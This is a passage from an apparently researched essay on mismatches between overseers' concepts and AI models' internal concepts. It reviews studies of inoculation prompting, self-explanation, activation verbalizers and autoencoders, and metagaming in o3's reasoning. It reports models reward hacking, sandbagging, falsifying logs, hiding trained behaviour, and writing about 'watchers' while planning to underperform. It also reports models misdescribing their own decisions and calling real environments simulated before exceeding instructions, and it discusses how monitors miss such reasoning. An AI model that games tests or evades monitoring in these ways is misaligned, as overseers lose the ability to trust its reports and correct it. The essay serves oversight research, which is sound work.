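|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| English instruction | 4.9% | 75.6% |
| New token | 4.4% | 29.7% |

The 75.6% shows that inoculation had hidden the habit instead of removing it. But it is compatible with a distinction based on permission, because a model that hard-codes at a user's request is following instructions. Before any training, the same model hard-coded on request 31.5% of the time.

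Africa and Holmes's control experiments are harder to reconcile with the permission explanation. They also inoculated models with a new token that started as a copy of the word "thing" and learned no other meaning before the harmful training. They compared this token with the English instruction in models trained on dangerous advice about sports and finance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average danger of answers without a label was 0.126 after training with the English instruction and 0.152 after training with the meaningless token. Teaching the token a meaning first lowered its score only to 0.129. A label with no information about what is allowed therefore worked nearly as well as one that describes the behaviour.

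This seems to contradict the failure of Tan and colleagues' placebo, but half of Africa and Holmes's training examples were clean and had no label, so any marker that reliably separated the reckless answers from the clean ones may have been enough. Africa and Holmes also cite Riché and Warncke (2026), who attribute part of inoculation's effect to using any fixed prompt in training. The label's meaning also matters, however. When Africa and Holmes used English labels, a translation with the same meaning could bring the behaviour back too. The learned distinction probably combines the prompt's subject with its form, and permission may play little part in it.

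### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments trained models to copy examples, without a reward. Reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a score for its own answers, is closer to how developers use reward models. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models received a hint during training and exploited a loophole in nearly every attempt. When the researchers removed the hint, the hacking almost stopped. They call the behaviour "prompt-conditioned rather than deeply internalized". But the hint, as printed in the paper, is only "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly", which doesn't clearly permit cheating. This result is therefore also better evidence that the models responded to a prompt than that they learned a concept of permission.

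Anthropic has used inoculation in production. According to Africa and Holmes, it was part of high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They cite a study by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that such techniques haven't solved the problem in practice, and attributes most of the problem to rewards on tasks that are hard to check.

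How broadly reward hacking generalises isn't settled. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that models which learned to hack production coding tasks became misaligned in other ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, looked for the same effect outside Anthropic's systems and found low misalignment rates with wide error bars. A commenter on their post agrees that this makes their inoculation results hard to interpret. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a model that learned to hack, and sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar tasks, without becoming broadly misaligned. An overseer would call the behaviour cheating in all of these cases, but what the model learned from it seems to depend on the rest of its training.

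## Asking the model to describe itself

Feature labels, rubrics and the named dimensions of a reward model all describe a model in words that a person or another model chose. If outsiders impose their own concepts, a model should describe itself better, because it already uses the distinctions being described. Experiments do find some of what researchers call *privileged access*, meaning that a model can report things about itself that an outsider with the same evidence can't. But the advantage is often small, and the self-descriptions still get most of their vocabulary from outside.

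### Learning to label its own features

A user can't ask a chatbot what a particular feature in its ninth layer responds to, because neither has a way to refer to the feature. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, solved this by putting the feature into the question. Before its first layer, a language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers took a question such as "What does … mean at layer 9?" and inserted the feature's direction where the missing word's embedding would go. They then trained a copy of the model, the explainer, to answer with the feature's label, without showing it the texts that activate the feature.

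The researchers wanted to know whether a copy of the subject model, Llama-3.1-8B, would explain the subject model's features better than other models would. For two of the other models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, they added a linear map from the subject model's activations to the explaining model's.

GPT-4.1-mini compared the explainers' labels for 1,550 held-out features with reference labels. The researchers also calculated simulation scores, which measure how well a description predicts the real activations. They then gave the explainers full activations from web text. These activations mix many features, and no explainer had been trained on them. All scores below are out of 100.

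| Explainer | Agreement with reference labels | Simulation score, features | Simulation score, full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject model) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map trained from scratch | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map pre-trained | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| No explainer, label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |

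When describing SAE features, the best of the other models scored nearly as high as the subject model, Llama-3.1-8B. On full activations, Llama scored more than twice as high as Qwen. Qwen did worse than a lookup of the most similar training feature, so it had apparently learned to read SAE directions rather than Llama's activations in general. Llama also learned faster, reaching 71–89% of its final scores with 0.8% of the training features, while Qwen reached 24–66%.

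Another language model wrote the reference labels, which came from Neuronpedia. The explainers learned to imitate these labels, and the simulator was also trained on Neuronpedia labels. Llama may have had better access to its own features than Qwen did, but both learned to describe those features in the labels' wording. An explainer that reproduces a familiar phrase for a feature with no ordinary name still gets the maximum score.

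Some of the borrowed labels were also wrong. Li and colleagues read 100 of the answers that had scored zero. They traced 43.5% of these failures to poor reference labels and another 11% to errors by the judge. About 27% were explainer errors, and the remaining 18% involved features that are active too rarely to characterise. One of the poor reference labels mentioned computational and algorithmic processes, although the feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The explainer's label, about comparisons and contrasts, was much better.

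The explainer's labels also had a slightly higher average simulation score than the reference labels, 45.1 against 43.3, so the explainer had probably learned to do more than copy them. However, the breakdown covers only answers that disagreed completely with the reference. If the explainer had reproduced a bad label, it would have scored well, and this check couldn't have caught the error.

### Explaining decisions

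Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested something closer to what users do when they ask a model for its reasons. A model decides, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Five other models then predict what it will decide about a second patient who differs in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The explanation's value is the share of the prediction error that it removes:

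gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models, the gains from self-explanations ranged from 11% to 37%.

To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer.

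| Family of the model making the decision | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from another family's explanation | Difference in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations were better in every model family, but outsiders' explanations provided 88–95% of the benefit. Most of the value therefore came from having any sensible account of why a model might give that answer. Part of the remaining advantage may come from the reasoning that some models write before answering, which outsiders didn't see. That reasoning can't account for all of it, because the Gemma 3 models don't write any and still had an advantage of 1.7 points.

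Self-explanations can also misstate when the model applies a principle. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved, although the same principle covered that case. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors wrongly predict the model's decision in the second case after reading it. Roughly 5–15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. Explanations also helped predictors much less with moral dilemmas (a 6% gain) than with diabetes diagnoses (43%), and the concepts in an oversight rubric are probably more like those in moral dilemmas.

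The tasks made it easy for the model to find the right words, because each description listed attributes such as age and blood pressure. The model only had to say which of these mattered. Asking it to explain a distinction that nobody has listed would be a harder test.

Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the effects of interventions. In one task, Qwen3-8B predicted whether and how its answer to a question would change if someone removed a hint such as "The answer is B". It was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B predicting Qwen's answers. In another task, Qwen predicted the effect of replacing part of its activations and scored 64.0%, compared with 54.1% for Llama. Without training, Qwen scored below 10% on both tasks.

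But when the researchers trained Qwen for the second task without giving it the replacement activation, it still scored 59.9%, so it must have relied mostly on the prompt's text and on processing that text as the subject model would. Processing text this way gives Qwen an advantage over Llama, but it doesn't require Qwen to examine its own activations.

### Privileged access or a shared format

The predecessor model Llama-3-8B explained Llama-3.1-8B's features about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, so the advantage doesn't depend on being the same model. Li and colleagues found that the advantage roughly follows the similarity between the two models' activations. On texts that activate the features, that similarity was 94% for Llama-3-8B, 54% for Llama-3.1-70B with a pre-trained map, and about zero for Qwen. When they repeated the experiment with Gemma 2 9B as the subject model, its instruction-tuned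 version did better than Gemma 2 9B itself (57% agreement versus 43%).

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such an advantage simply follows from the architecture, because a model's layers already work with its own activations, while an outsider first has to learn to translate them. They say introspection in the strict sense requires a model to represent its internal states as internal states, and accurate reports alone don't establish that. A crude rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation became unusually large could also produce accurate reports.

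An overseer may not care whether an accurate report counts as introspection. But if a model's advantage in reading its own activations comes only from a shared format, a good enough translator should remove it, and some evidence suggests that it does. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a system in which one model reads the activations of several others. An adapter, a small trained network, converts each activation into a series of embeddings, and the reading model uses these to answer questions without seeing the original text. On a measure of similarity in meaning to the correct answers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.379 when reading its own activations. When reading Llama's activations, Qwen3-4B scored 0.369 and the larger Qwen3-14B scored 0.388.

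This may be compatible with the poor results of Qwen and Llama-3.1-70B in Li and colleagues' study, because the translation there was a single linear map. Improving only that map raised Llama-3.1-70B's score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8, so a better translator might have closed more of the gap. The tasks also differed, since *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses questions about the input, such as a person's profession or the gist of a passage. A reader can recover "dentist" from an activation without learning what else the model groups with dentists, which is what an overseer needs to know when looking for a concept mismatch.

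Another verbalizer shows how unusual concepts can be filtered out before training begins. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to label SAE features from their directions, again using Neuronpedia labels. The largest model agreed with the reference label for 56% of features in the strictest general test, at its best layer, compared with 39% for the medium-sized model and 17% for the smallest. Adapters let the largest model label the smaller models' features too. The researchers acknowledge that agreement with the reference doesn't establish that a label is correct. They trained only on features whose activating texts shared a coherent pattern and whose labels were specific and well supported. This filter is a reasonable way to remove bad labels, but it also removes features that people can't name.

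Models may be especially poor at reporting distinctions that have no ordinary meaning. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B was given short descriptions of actions, each with a label calculated from the model's activations. It then had to predict the labels for new descriptions. It did well when the labels reflected whether the action was ethically wrong, presumably because it could learn them from the meaning of the texts, as someone without access to its activations could. When the researchers defined the labels by an arbitrary direction in the activations, accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. However, the model may not use the distinction that an arbitrary direction represents, so this result doesn't show that models can't report unnamed concepts they do use.

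A model can also apply a word for its own states to different cases than a researcher would. Lindsey (2025) told Claude models that researchers might inject a "thought" into their activations, and the models sometimes detected these injections. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but prompted the model to be obsessed with a topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections too. Even when the models had the option to answer that they had been manipulated through the prompt, they didn't reliably tell the two apart. When one of these models reports an injected thought, the report may mean little more than that something is unusual.

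Singh and colleagues describe a result that is harder to explain away, from Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary agents, such as choosing between apartments. Each agent gave randomly chosen weights to five attributes, and the training data showed only the choices. When the researchers later asked the model how heavily it had weighed each attribute, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. Training on examples of accurate self-reports raised the correlation to 0.74 for agents outside those examples. A model not trained on these choices couldn't guess the weights, so GPT-4o could put into words something it had learned only from examples, although the researchers had again supplied the names of the attributes.

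### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic published natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026. Their main training tests whether a second model can rebuild an activation from its description, so it doesn't need correct descriptions to learn from. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs from two modified copies of the subject model.

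1. The *activation verbalizer* receives an activation in place of one word in its prompt and writes a description of four or five short passages.
2. The *activation reconstructor*, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and produces an activation.
3. Training brings the reconstructor's output closer to the original activation. At the same time, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions.

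If h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the fraction of variance explained is

FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the average activation would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If producing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.50 and using the descriptions reduces it to 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

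This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE went up. The researchers therefore gave both models a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned to reconstruct the activation from the summary. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

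The warm start also supplies a ready-made vocabulary. Claude saw only the text, not the activation, and its prompt suggested kinds of features to look for, such as genre, tone and unfinished grammar. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the prompt deliberately "leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases. A penalty in later training discouraged the verbalizer from moving far from this starting point, and Claude's style of short paragraphs with bold headings persisted to the end of training.

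The main training doesn't tie the verbalizer to the content of Claude's summaries, and the rise in FVE shows that the descriptions came to carry much more information. They seem to carry it in their ordinary meaning, since paraphrasing them, reordering their parts or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. This is evidence against a private code, but it also suggests that the verbalizer isn't coining terms for distinctions that English has no words for. It would have to explain such a distinction in existing words or leave it in the 20–40% of the variance that the descriptions don't capture. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that has a hidden trigger for bad behaviour but may be unable to put the trigger into words. Much of the missing variance may be ordinary detail, so it can't be used to estimate how many concepts lack names.

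### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful reconstruction only shows that a text contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does. For example, a library's shelf mark is enough to find a book but may be useless as a summary of it.

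Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one publicly released NLA, using its reconstructor to measure which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The activation's own description fitted better than one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then made a single claim in the description false. The original fitted better than the altered version only 60.2% of the time in 35 cases, which isn't clearly better than guessing (the standard error was 6.7 points). The false claims concerned the content of the conversation, which anyone can check. The test didn't cover claims about what a model believes or intends, which are harder to check and matter more to an overseer.

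Anthropic's results support the same conclusion. Given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Its descriptions were right about themes more often than about details, and claims that recurred at several token positions were more likely to be true. Removing true claims from a description hurt the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but only on average. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

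An invented quotation is a misapplication that a reader can catch by checking the text. A description with the right theme but the wrong boundary is harder to catch, so the case studies are most convincing when a description led to a prediction that the researchers could confirm independently. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the answer was in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began and before any plausible cue, such as the word "vodka". The researchers guessed that the training data contained prompts translated into English whose answers had stayed in the original language, and they later found such data. This discovery is good evidence that the activations carried information about Russian, whether or not the model "believed" that the user was a Russian speaker.

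NLAs also helped an auditing agent investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and to hide this. The training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of such flaws. With an NLA, the agent could find the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data, and the NLA's descriptions sometimes named the study. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so its mentions of the study could have come from its own training rather than from the activation. Descriptions from an NLA for a later layer, however, included individual flaws and never reward models in general, which suggests that the descriptions depended at least partly on the activations.

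In two other experiments, the researchers edited the descriptions. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit-related words in the description with mouse-related ones, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then switched to a "mouse" or "house" rhyme about half the time. In the second experiment, the user asked for an odd number but a system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference the same way, the model gave odd numbers more often.

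Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude from the second result that the description captures the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the added difference carries the content of the edit and the model reacts as if the prompt had mentioned a penalty. On that reading, the state affects the choice but might represent the instructions or be a tendency towards a certain answer. The original behaviour was also fragile and didn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

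The same question arises for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any sampled token referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the flag rate or left it unchanged, and steering the model's activations towards or away from evaluation awareness changed the rate in the expected direction.

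Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but point out that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark format would respond to the same manipulations. If the state represents one of those instead, the label "evaluation awareness" would cover different cases than an overseer expects, and it would mislead the overseer about a test that looks like ordinary work. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic's internal coding sessions, the only two flagged were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions may also pick up evaluations as a topic. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need artificial-looking prompts from real users and tests whose format doesn't reveal that they are tests.

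### Teaching a model a new word

If existing words don't fit, researchers can add one, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed in their position paper. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They add a new word to the model's vocabulary and collect responses that show a concept, such as flattery, incorrect answers or a certain length. They then train only the word's embedding, until requests containing the word produce such responses. Because all other parameters stay fixed, the word can only bring out behaviour the model was already capable of. Africa and Holmes's new token for inoculation works in a similar way.

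The researchers can then ask the model what the word means, a method they call self-verbalization. For a word trained on incorrect answers, the model described a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers. People usually distinguish incomplete answers from incorrect ones, so the explanation suggests that the word covers a different set of answers from the concept behind the training examples. But the model may also have explained the word badly.

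*Plug-in evaluation* tests the explanation by substituting it for the new word in the prompt and measuring whether the responses still show the concept. This tests a description more directly than reconstructing an activation does, because it measures the description's effect on the model's behavior. But a description that covers the wrong set of responses can still pass. If the score only counts incorrect answers, "answer incorrectly" and "answer incoherently" could both score well. Telling them apart would require a separate score for coherence.

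Plug-in evaluation can also reveal words that affect a model in ways that people wouldn't expect. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call these *machine-only synonyms*. For example, a model gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word that stood for short answers. Someone reading the model's explanation would probably have dismissed "lack" as a mistake, but putting it into the prompt reduced the average length of the responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8.

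It is hard to say how far this result generalises. "Lack" suggests that something is missing, so people asked to write "a lack answer" might also write less. Other unexpected words in the same position could also shorten responses by making the request confusing. Comparing "lack" with a set of random words, and giving people the same requests, would show how specific the effect is to this word and to machines. The result also concerns only length. Someone who asks for brevity wants a concise answer, but a shorter answer may instead leave out information they need.

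One memorable word also doesn't tell us how common such synonyms are. To estimate that, researchers could collect every synonym a model offers for many new words, have people guess which ones will work, and count how often the ones people thought unlikely to work do. They would also need new words for concepts that come from the model. Flattery and brevity are the overseer's concepts, and training a word on chosen examples has the same limitation as training a probe on them. Moves that AlphaZero prefers but grandmasters don't would be a better starting point.

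Even if they are rare, machine-only synonyms complicate the evidence that NLA descriptions use words in their ordinary sense. Denamganaï checked for a private code by having an uninvolved language model rewrite the descriptions, and the reconstructions hardly changed. But if language models share some meanings that people don't, another model's rewrite could preserve those meanings. People would have to write the paraphrases to rule this out.

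## Observations of frontier models' reasoning

A model's chain of thought depends less on researchers' words than its descriptions of itself do, because the model writes it to solve a problem and nobody gives it a list of concepts to use. Readers still have to work out what the words mean, and OpenAI researchers had trouble doing so in the best-documented case of a mismatch in a frontier model.

### Does the model think it is being tested?

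Developers often test a model's behaviour in invented situations. In one, called Log Falsification, the model has recorded values above a required limit and can avoid a penalty by changing the logs. If the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, it may behave well only for that reason. Overseers therefore search its reasoning for evaluation awareness, which Anthropic's researchers also looked for with natural language autoencoders.

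In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI traced this kind of reasoning through part of the training of the company's reasoning model o3. This part was reinforcement learning on capability tasks, before any safety training. The share of alignment-test samples in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests.

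When the researchers showed the model transcripts and asked which came from evaluations, it didn't do significantly better than before, so there was little evidence that it had become better at recognising tests. Its reasoning also often lacked the belief that they wanted to measure. In one sample it considered how "the evaluation" might classify its answer, then referred to "the training environment" as if the two were the same. In another it used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. The researchers found it hard to say whether the model thought it was in an alignment test, or even in training.

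They adopted a broader category, *metagaming*, which they define as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. The word comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge that the character doesn't have. A model that avoids running forbidden code because a monitor might notice is metagaming, whether it is in training, in a test or working for a customer. A wrong guess about what the grader wants also counts. Reasoning about grading and oversight doesn't count if the scenario openly provides all the information about them.

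On difficult engineering tests, metagaming increased during this stage of training, while evaluation awareness, a narrower category, stayed at zero. The zero is partly a matter of definition, because evaluation awareness requires the model to write that someone is testing its alignment. A model has no reason to write that when its reasoning is about hidden unit tests. Even so, an overseer who tracked only evaluation awareness would have concluded that nothing was changing on these tasks.

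A controlled comparison provides better evidence. In one version of a test called Sandbagging QA, the prompt tells the model that it is in an evaluation and that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment. In the other version, scoring below the threshold blocks deployment. The model knows it is in an evaluation both times, so a measure of that knowledge should give similar results. The researchers tried many definitions of evaluation awareness, and the measures rose significantly over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform. The reasoning evidently depended on the consequences of the score, not just on whether there was a test.

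They also tried steering the model's activations along a direction taken from contrasting examples of evaluation and deployment. If the model's behaviour depended on that contrast, steering in opposite directions should have had opposite effects, but on some tests steering either way removed the misaligned actions. The researchers conclude that "eval vs deployment" is "not the correct concept, at least for this model". A poorly chosen direction could also produce these results, so I wouldn't draw a strong conclusion from this experiment alone.

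The evidence suggests that "evaluation awareness" draws a distinction that wasn't important in o3's reasoning. It doesn't show that o3 had a concept with the same boundary as "metagaming". People devised that category too, and a broader category will nearly always cover more cases, whether or not it matches one of the model's concepts.

### After training

Metagaming persisted after OpenAI trained o3 for safety. The table compares the model at the end of capability training with the released version.

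| Test | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, released | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The apparent success in the last row could mean that the model learned to keep honest logs for good reasons, or that it learned not to write down its reasoning about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell which.

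The rates were far lower in real use. A monitor flagged metagaming, and people confirmed it, in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the deployment environment. The samples came from different models, so the two rates aren't comparable. A commenter on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a related post, guessed that similar traffic from o3's time would have shown more metagaming.

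### Two measures of newer models

Overseers now have two categories for similar behaviour, metagaming and writing about being tested, and can reach different conclusions about the same model depending on which they use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (2026) reports that a monitor model found slightly more metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol's chains of thought than in GPT-5.5's. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found GPT-5.6 Sol far less likely than GPT-5.5 to write that it was being tested. The two groups used different tests, so the choice of category may not explain the whole difference.

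A similar disagreement appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own past coding tasks with Astra, using another model to simulate software tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. By that measure, the simulation looks noticeably artificial to Astra, although the 0.76% isn't a clean baseline because the original traffic came from a mixture of models. But metagaming was almost equally common in the simulation and in real traffic, which OpenAI counts as evidence that the simulation is realistic. OpenAI puts more weight on a third measure, in which a judge model mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

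Metagaming is too broad a category for some purposes. If a test measures whether a model can write in capitals, for example, reasoning about unit tests doesn't invalidate the result. In the Astra card, OpenAI therefore distinguishes *oversight gaming*, where the model acts on its reasoning about oversight in a way that undermines what the test was meant to show. The distinction matters in a test that plants a vulnerable server outside the agent's assigned task to see whether the agent attacks it. A model may recognize that it is in an evaluation without considering that the server might be a trap. In this test, Astra's metagaming was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, while GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about the trap.

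The new category requires a causal link between the reasoning and the action, but the monitor only reads the reasoning, so OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor's verdicts don't establish causation. The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar difficulty when it tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation, but the institute couldn't yet say how much this affected Astra's actions. The institute also notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions. A sentence such as "this is probably a simulation" may state a belief or work more like an excuse.

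In 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, Astra wrote that it was being tested. Because of these rates and the short testing time, Apollo didn't consider the low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

### Watchers, scoreboards and Redwood

The words in o3's reasoning also changed during training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first but became more common, and that a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario that might observe or grade the model. In o3's later reasoning, for example, "scoreboard" could mean whatever was going to score the answer, rather than a stadium scoreboard in an invented story about a football club.

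The researchers found these terms only through extensive manual review. A standard way to find odd vocabulary is to compare how often each word occurs in the reasoning and in ordinary web text. This easily picks out words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which o3 sometimes repeated to the point of nonsense. But "watchers" looks normal in a sentence. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes o3 planning to underperform while trying "to appear plausible to watchers". A reader could easily take "watchers" as a slightly literary way of saying "anyone watching". One commenter on the post thought the word was obviously religious, and another found it unsurprising that a writer would imagine a reader.

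The independent evaluator METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but named the wrong organisation as the evaluator, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Schoen and Nitishinskaya aren't sure this was a mistake, because the model seemed to use "Redwood" for nearly anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. Across their five main tests, it used the word more often than "OpenAI". If the model was using "Redwood" as a general term, METR misread its reasoning as expressing a false belief.

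However, a model can give a word a new meaning without having a new concept. If "watchers" simply means graders and monitors, the model and the overseer group the same things together and differ only in the word they use. That can still cause misapplication, because a monitor that reads "watchers" in its everyday sense will miss the reference to oversight. "Redwood" is more likely to involve a concept mismatch, since its uses range over deception, evaluation and alignment, and no single English word covers them all. But nobody has tested whether the model treats those cases alike in its behaviour.

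### Drift, or one family's habit

Researchers and commenters on LessWrong disagree about how general these changes are. Some see semantic drift as the normal result of reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, since such training doesn't require words to keep their meaning, but they don't claim that models invent whole languages. In the comments on 1a3orn's post, Schoen cites a Meta paper reporting that gibberish usually declines early in training but can increase later, when the model happens to succeed after writing some. Another commenter, Jozdien, points out that DeepSeek had to add a reward for consistent language when it trained its R1 model, and that this slightly reduced performance.

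Others think the strangest reasoning is specific to OpenAI's models, particularly o3. They have read many transcripts from DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemini and other model families, including models more capable than o3, and found the text much closer to ordinary English. They attribute o3's strange reasoning to a bad starting point or a flawed training setup. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 partly on o3's reasoning, the same words in GPT-5's reasoning aren't independent evidence.

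Jozdien lists R1 and Grok 4 among the models with strange reasoning, but some of the sceptics find R1 quite readable.

Some evidence on the sceptical side comes from DeepSeek V3.2, whose reasoning becomes terse during long problems. It drops verbs and shortens animal names, so that "Dog" becomes "Dg". This shortening can use more tokens, since "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. One passage of 92 tokens would have taken 89 with the words written out. The model also made a mistake in Chinese that is typical of people typing on a phonetic keyboard. It was probably imitating hurried human notes, so text can look alien without being alien. This is weak evidence about "watchers", because that word was given a new meaning rather than abbreviated.

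Comparisons between model families are less conclusive because Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally exposed chains of thought to the training signal. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic did this in about 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that this was at least its second such accident. Claude's reasoning may therefore be readable because of that training pressure. OpenAI concluded that the effects of its own accident were probably small, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepts the argument.

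Sceptics fairly object that if hidden pressure can explain every readable model, no readable model could count against the drift theory. The effect of such pressure is also hard to predict. Participants who compared versions of o3 reported that most of its repetitive nonsense appeared after safety training, which had included examples of reasoning to copy.

Evidence from more recent OpenAI models is inconclusive. Excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max resemble o3's reasoning. In GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.55% of reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% in GPT-5, and the non-Latin words often made sense in context. Some later models write much more ordinary English. People disagree about whether this comes from better training or from direct pressure on the text.

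1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange reasoning. Several could be true at once, and only some involve a concept that an overseer would need to translate. Removing the strange words should hurt the model's performance a great deal if they belong to a more efficient language, but should make little difference if they are useless habits that training happened to reward. The words could also be meaningless but useful, as a pause that helps the model escape a repetitive line of thought. The other possible causes are deliberate concealment, random drift and conflict between tendencies in the model.

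I think the evidence that words changed meaning in o3 is good, because the researchers tracked what the words referred to from one stage of training to the next. We don't know whether words also change meaning in other model families, which matters a lot for estimating how common mismatches are.

### Scheming, knowing and pretending

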